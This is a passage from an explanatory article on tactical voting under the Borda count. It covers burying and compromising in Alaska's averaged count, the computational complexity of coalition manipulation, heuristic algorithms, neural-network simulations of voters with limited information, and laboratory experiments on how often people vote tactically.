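|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 400,369.5 | 375,646 | 355,962.5 | Begich |
| 22,204 Peltola supporters move Begich from second to last | 378,165.5 | 375,646 | 378,166.5 | Palin |
| 24,000 do so, and 3,678 Palin supporters move Peltola from second to first | 376,369.5 | 379,324 | 376,284.5 | Peltola |

Peltola's supporters could not have elected her by burying Begich, however many of them tried. They already ranked her first, so burying him would not have raised her score, which was below the average of 377,326 and therefore too low to win. The 22,204 voters in the second row would have elected the candidate they liked least. To win, Peltola also needed at least 1,681 of Palin's supporters to compromise. The smallest coalition that could have elected her has 24,724 members, or 13% of the voters.

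Black's rule would not have helped Begich against either set of tactical ballots. Palin would have beaten him head to head, creating a cycle, so the Borda scores would have decided the election. Under the full-points rule, by contrast, 23,037 of Peltola's supporters could have elected her on their own by leaving Begich off their ballots, because doing so would have given Palin no points.

Fox and Bruyns argue that these opportunities have limited practical importance because voters are hard to coordinate. The averaged Alaskan count supports this argument, at least for large electorates. Even if all 3,678 available Palin supporters had compromised, Peltola would have won only if between 21,046 and 27,039 of her own supporters had buried Begich. Begich would still have won if fewer had done so, and Palin would have won if more had.

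## What burying voters need to know, and whether people do it

With only three candidates in the averaged Alaskan count, Peltola's supporters could not bury Begich without raising Palin. With four or more, a coalition can divide the middle places among several candidates so that none of them overtakes X. To do this well, its members need to know the other candidates' scores and how the rest of the coalition is voting.

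### Dividing the middle places

Here is an election with five voters and five candidates:

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, W, E, X, F |
| 1 | E, W, F, X, C |
| 1 | F, W, C, X, E |
| 2 | X, W, C, E, F |

W is the Condorcet winner and leads X by 15 points to 11. Each of X's two supporters can shift the margin by three points, so by the usual formula they are enough, but whether they succeed depends on how they rank C, E and F.

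| Ballots of X's two supporters | W | X | C | E | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 15 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 | W |
| X, C, E, F, W twice | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 8 | C |
| X, C, E, F, W and X, F, E, C, W | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | X |

The two voters can elect X only if they rank C, E and F differently. If their ballots are identical, whichever of these three comes second gains six points and finishes with 12.

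If the burying voters can't consult each other, and each puts C, E and F in a random order between X and W, X wins outright one time in six and ties for first half the time. One time in three they elect C, E or F, all of whom they like less than W. In a large coalition, random orders would mostly even out, so agreeing on an order matters most in committees.

### Hard in theory

C, E and F each have six points from the other three voters, so each can take four more and stay behind X. If both tactical voters rank W last, each gives these three candidates 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. They can use trial and error to find two orders that give each candidate a total of four points. With 20 middle candidates, however, each ballot has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

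Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, proved that deciding whether two voters can elect X under the Borda count is NP-complete. Checking whether a given pair of ballots works is easy. But a method that quickly answered the question for every possible election could also be used to quickly solve a large family of hard problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

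The proof uses elections in which one rival is so strong that the two voters must both rank X first and that rival last. A weak candidate can safely take second place on both ballots. Each of the other k candidates can take only a certain number of points before overtaking X. These limits add up to the number of points the voters must give these candidates, so each candidate must receive exactly its limit. The voters must therefore find two orderings of the numbers from 1 to k that, added position by position, give k specified totals, a problem other researchers had already shown to be hard.

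Betzler and colleagues independently proved the same result using elections with only three honest voters, according to *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014). With two honest voters, the problem is easy. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020) gives a simple solution in which each tactical voter takes a different honest ballot, reverses it and moves X to the top. Any other candidate gets at most m−1 points from an honest ballot and its reversal, so at most 2(m−1) in total. X gets that many from the two tactical ballots alone, so X at least ties for first place. By the same argument, a coalition of half the electorate can always secure at least a tie.

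### Easy in practice

A single tactical voter can simply rank X first, then the other candidates from lowest current score to highest. Zuckerman and colleagues extended this method to coalitions by adding one tactical ballot at a time and recalculating the scores after each. They proved that this greedy method needs at most one more voter than the minimum.

In an example from Davies and colleagues, two honest voters rank the candidates W, C, E, X and E, W, C, X. The greedy method adds three ballots:

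| Ballots counted so far | W | X | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest ballots | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Add X, C, E, W | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Add X, C, E, W | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Add X, W, E, C | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Two tactical ballots, one ranking X, E, C, W and the other X, C, W, E, would have been enough to tie all four candidates at six points. Davies and colleagues count a tie as a win for the coalition, so by their standard the greedy method used one voter too many, though three is the minimum if X must win outright. One of the two ballots ranks W third instead of last, because W is no longer the only candidate who could beat X.

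The greedy method goes wrong because it completes each ballot before starting the next. Davies and colleagues instead treat the coalition's points as a single pool. With two tactical voters and five candidates, the pool contains two each of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each candidate must receive two of these numbers. They proved that any such division can be rearranged into valid ballots without changing the totals, so a coalition can decide on the totals before filling in the ballots.

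They tried two ways of dividing the pool. Largest Fit repeatedly gives the largest remaining number to the candidate with the lowest total. Average Fit also accounts for how many more numbers each candidate must receive. The tests covered elections with 4 to 128 candidates. In one set of tests, the honest voters' rankings were independent and random, and in the other they tended to be similar.

| Method | Found the minimum, independent rankings | Found the minimum, similar rankings |
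|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | 99.7% |
| Number of elections | 32,502 | 31,529 |

A coalition can often be sure that it has found the minimum number of voters it needs. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010) point out in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* that if another method succeeds with one voter fewer than the greedy method, no smaller coalition can succeed.

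Computational hardness therefore does little to protect the Borda count. Davies and colleagues call it "only a weak barrier", and it may be weaker still. A coalition with one more voter than it needs can use the greedy method without solving the hard problem. The problem also becomes hard only as the number of candidates grows, and most public elections have few. Baldwin's rule is harder to manipulate, as is the similar Nanson's rule, which eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score in each round. For these rules, the problem is NP-complete even for a single tactical voter, and the simple methods worked much less well in tests.

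### How much one voter needs to know

All these methods assume that the coalition knows the scores from everyone else's ballots, but real voters may have only a poll. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) used neural networks as tactical voters to test how much a single voter could gain from different kinds of partial information.

They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes on elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. Each network received the value its voter placed on every candidate, along with one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

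- the number of first choices each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- the winner of each one-on-one contest
- the one-on-one contests ranked by margin
- the exact margin of each contest
- the winner if everyone voted honestly

The network then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured how much the voter gained or lost by submitting it instead of an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least-liked candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal tactical voter who knew every ballot. They repeated the experiment for eight voting rules and three models of the electorate.

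Borda was highly manipulable even when the network was given only the winner of each one-on-one contest. Instant-runoff voting was quite resistant, largely because it was hard to know when and how to vote dishonestly, although the ideal voter could gain more under it than under some of the other rules. The least manipulable rules overall were maximin and Split Cycle, another rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. In one model, where voters prefer candidates close to them in a two-dimensional political space, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

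Black's rule was also fairly easy to manipulate, which Holliday and colleagues attribute to its use of Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner. Nanson's rule could be manipulated profitably in the other two models, even though manipulating it is computationally hard.

Knowing the margins of the one-on-one contests, or just their order of size, clearly helped voters manipulate only Borda and Black's rule, which makes sense because the margins determine the Borda scores. First-choice totals were much less useful. In six-candidate elections, they were enough to profitably manipulate only plurality, though Borda may be a borderline case.

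A poll of first choices would therefore be a poor guide for someone thinking of burying W. In the 60 to 40 election, burying can succeed only if most of W's supporters rank X second, but such a poll would show the same lead for W whether they ranked X second or last. A poll of full rankings would give voters the information they need.

The experiment shows what a voter could learn to do, not whether people would do it. The average network trained on about 600 batches of 512 elections, far more practice than any committee member gets. All the other voters were honest, so the networks never had to account for anyone else burying.

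### Three-person committees in Bonn

Nobody can observe voters' true preferences in real elections, but experimenters can create preferences in a laboratory by paying each voter an amount that depends on who wins.

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, did this at the University of Bonn with 144 participants in committees of three. The committees used the Borda count to choose among four options, with the following preferences:

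| Voter | Ranking by payment |
|---|---|
| Informed voter | X, W, C, E |
| Second voter | W, X, C, E |
| Third voter | C, W, X, E |

W is the Condorcet winner, and E is a hopeless candidate. The second and third voters knew only their own payments. The informed voter also knew the preferences of the other two and, in half of the sessions, saw their actual ballots before voting. If the others voted honestly, the informed voter's choice had these effects:

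| Informed voter's ballot | W | X | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: X, W, C, E | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Burying: X, E, C, W | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Compromising: W, X, C, E | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only the burying ballot elects X outright. It needs E in second place, because C would tie with X if ranked there.

When informed voters knew only the others' preferences, 11% in one version of the experiment and 17% in another cast a ballot that would have elected X. When they could also see the others' ballots and had a chance to get a better result, 50% and 52% took it. The versions differed in whether X or W paid everyone the same amount, which had no significant effect.

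The low figures make sense given the risk. Burying leaves X only one point ahead of both W and C, so C wins if the second voter swaps X and C. The informed voter earned 14 units if X won, 9 if W won and 3 if C won, with each unit worth €0.30. Compared with a win for W, burying could therefore gain the voter five units or lose six. If burying could only elect X or C, it would pay more on average than a certain win for W only if X won more than six times out of eleven.

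In the sessions without ballots to look at, 47% of the informed voters instead compromised by moving W from second place to first. Several explained that they wanted to avoid their third and fourth choices. Although the informed voters knew that burying the front-runner could elect their favourite, they compromised to protect it about three times as often as they buried it.

A later control experiment with 96 new participants showed that information changed behaviour. When nobody knew anyone else's preferences, 81% of those in the informed voter's position ranked the options honestly, compared with 31% in the main experiment. But in both experiments, about a quarter of the other voters cast dishonest ballots despite having no information they could use. Kube and Puppe suggest that some people who have taken the trouble to attend an experiment feel they ought to do more than report their preferences.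 Experimenters should therefore not count every dishonest ballot as tactical.

Kube and Puppe regard the figure of about one half as an upper bound because real elections are more complicated, but it could be higher outside the experiment. Each participant was the informed voter only once and learned no results until the end, so nobody could improve with practice. Real voters might also care more about the result than the participants cared about a possible gain of €1.50.

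### Repeated elections

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the Borda count with plurality and with approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. Voters misreported their preferences most often under Borda and least often under plurality. They were also least likely under Borda, and most likely under plurality, to choose a best response, meaning a ballot that gave them the best result they could get.

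Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, gave voters more practice. Groups of seven held eight elections in a row, learning the result after each, and every participant took part in three such series. The preferences, with the Condorcet winner labelled W, were as follows:

| Voters | Ranking by payment |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, W, C, B |
| 3 | B, W, C, A |
| 2 | C, W, A, B |

If everyone votes honestly, W wins the Borda count with 14 points to 11 for C, 9 for B and 8 for A. Participants in half of the Borda groups knew everyone's preferences, while the rest knew only their own preferences and the past results.

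| Ballot or result | Preferences known | Preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | 42% | 47% |
| Favourite first, least-liked candidate not last | 22% | 24% |
| Favourite second | 25% | 19% |
| Elections won by W | 73% | 72% |

Granic classes the second row as burying and the third as compromising. But only 57% of the ballots in the second row put W last; the rest put the voter's third choice last. So on about 13% of all ballots, voters ranked W last to help their favourite. The full share that buried W may be higher, since some voters may have lowered W from second place to third. Nearly all the compromising ballots put W first.

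Of the 112 participants who used the Borda count, only six voted honestly in more than 20 of their 24 elections. Sixty ranked W last in some elections and first in others, depending on earlier results. Unlike in Bonn, knowing other people's preferences made little difference to how often participants buried, probably because past results already showed which candidates were strong.

The burying and compromising largely cancelled out. In this electorate, the Borda count elected W, the Condorcet winner, in nearly three-quarters of the elections despite frequent tactical voting, and in about 85% of those in the final rounds. Plurality elected W in 54% of elections when the voters knew each other's preferences and in only 9% when they did not.

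However, the preferences made W unusually hard to defeat. If everyone else voted honestly, the two voters who liked C best could force a tie between C and W, but no group could elect its favourite outright. The three supporters of B would have hurt themselves by all burying W, because B would have stayed at nine points while A or C overtook it. W still lost more than a quarter of the elections, so dishonest ballots often changed the result, but no group could have counted on benefiting. Earlier three-candidate experiments with a similar design often ended in close three-way races under Borda, which is consistent with the theory of mutual burying.

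### When voters don't bury a compromise

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, ran three experiments with 5,820 participants in total. They tested several voting rules on electorates whose groups had different favourites but could also choose a compromise. The voters knew everyone's payments and received no results between elections.

In one set of six-voter elections, each of three pairs of voters had its own favourite, and everyone preferred an option with equal payments second. With honest voting, this option gets 12 Borda points and each of the others gets 8. It won 96.7% of the Borda elections and 38.9% of the plurality elections. An honest Borda ballot gives the equal option a third of the ballot's points, and the actual ballots gave it 35.4% on average. If some voters buried it, others more than offset this by ranking it first.

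Here, too, no pair of voters could have elected its favourite by burying the compromise. A second set of elections, with five options, is a harder test. The equal option has 14 points if everyone votes honestly, and a more profitable but less equal option has 12. Four of the six voters would earn more from the profitable option. Any two of them who share a favourite could elect it by ranking it first and moving the equal option towards the bottom.

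The equal option won 64.8% of these elections, far less than in the first set, and the profitable option won about a quarter. Yet burying does not seem to be the main explanation. The four voters who earned more from the profitable option gave the equal option 21.6% of their points on average, while an honest ballot from any of them would have given it 20%. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier found many strategic votes in their experiments, but some voters may have cared about fairness as well as money. If so, they were not misreporting their preferences when they ranked the equal option higher than their payments implied.

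Participants in the experiments by Kube and Puppe and by Granic voted independently, so each had to work out a tactic alone and guess what the others would do. Members of the Kiribati pact faced neither difficulty because they only had to follow their leaders' instructions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about unorganised voters than about parties or factions that can tell their supporters how to fill in their ballots.
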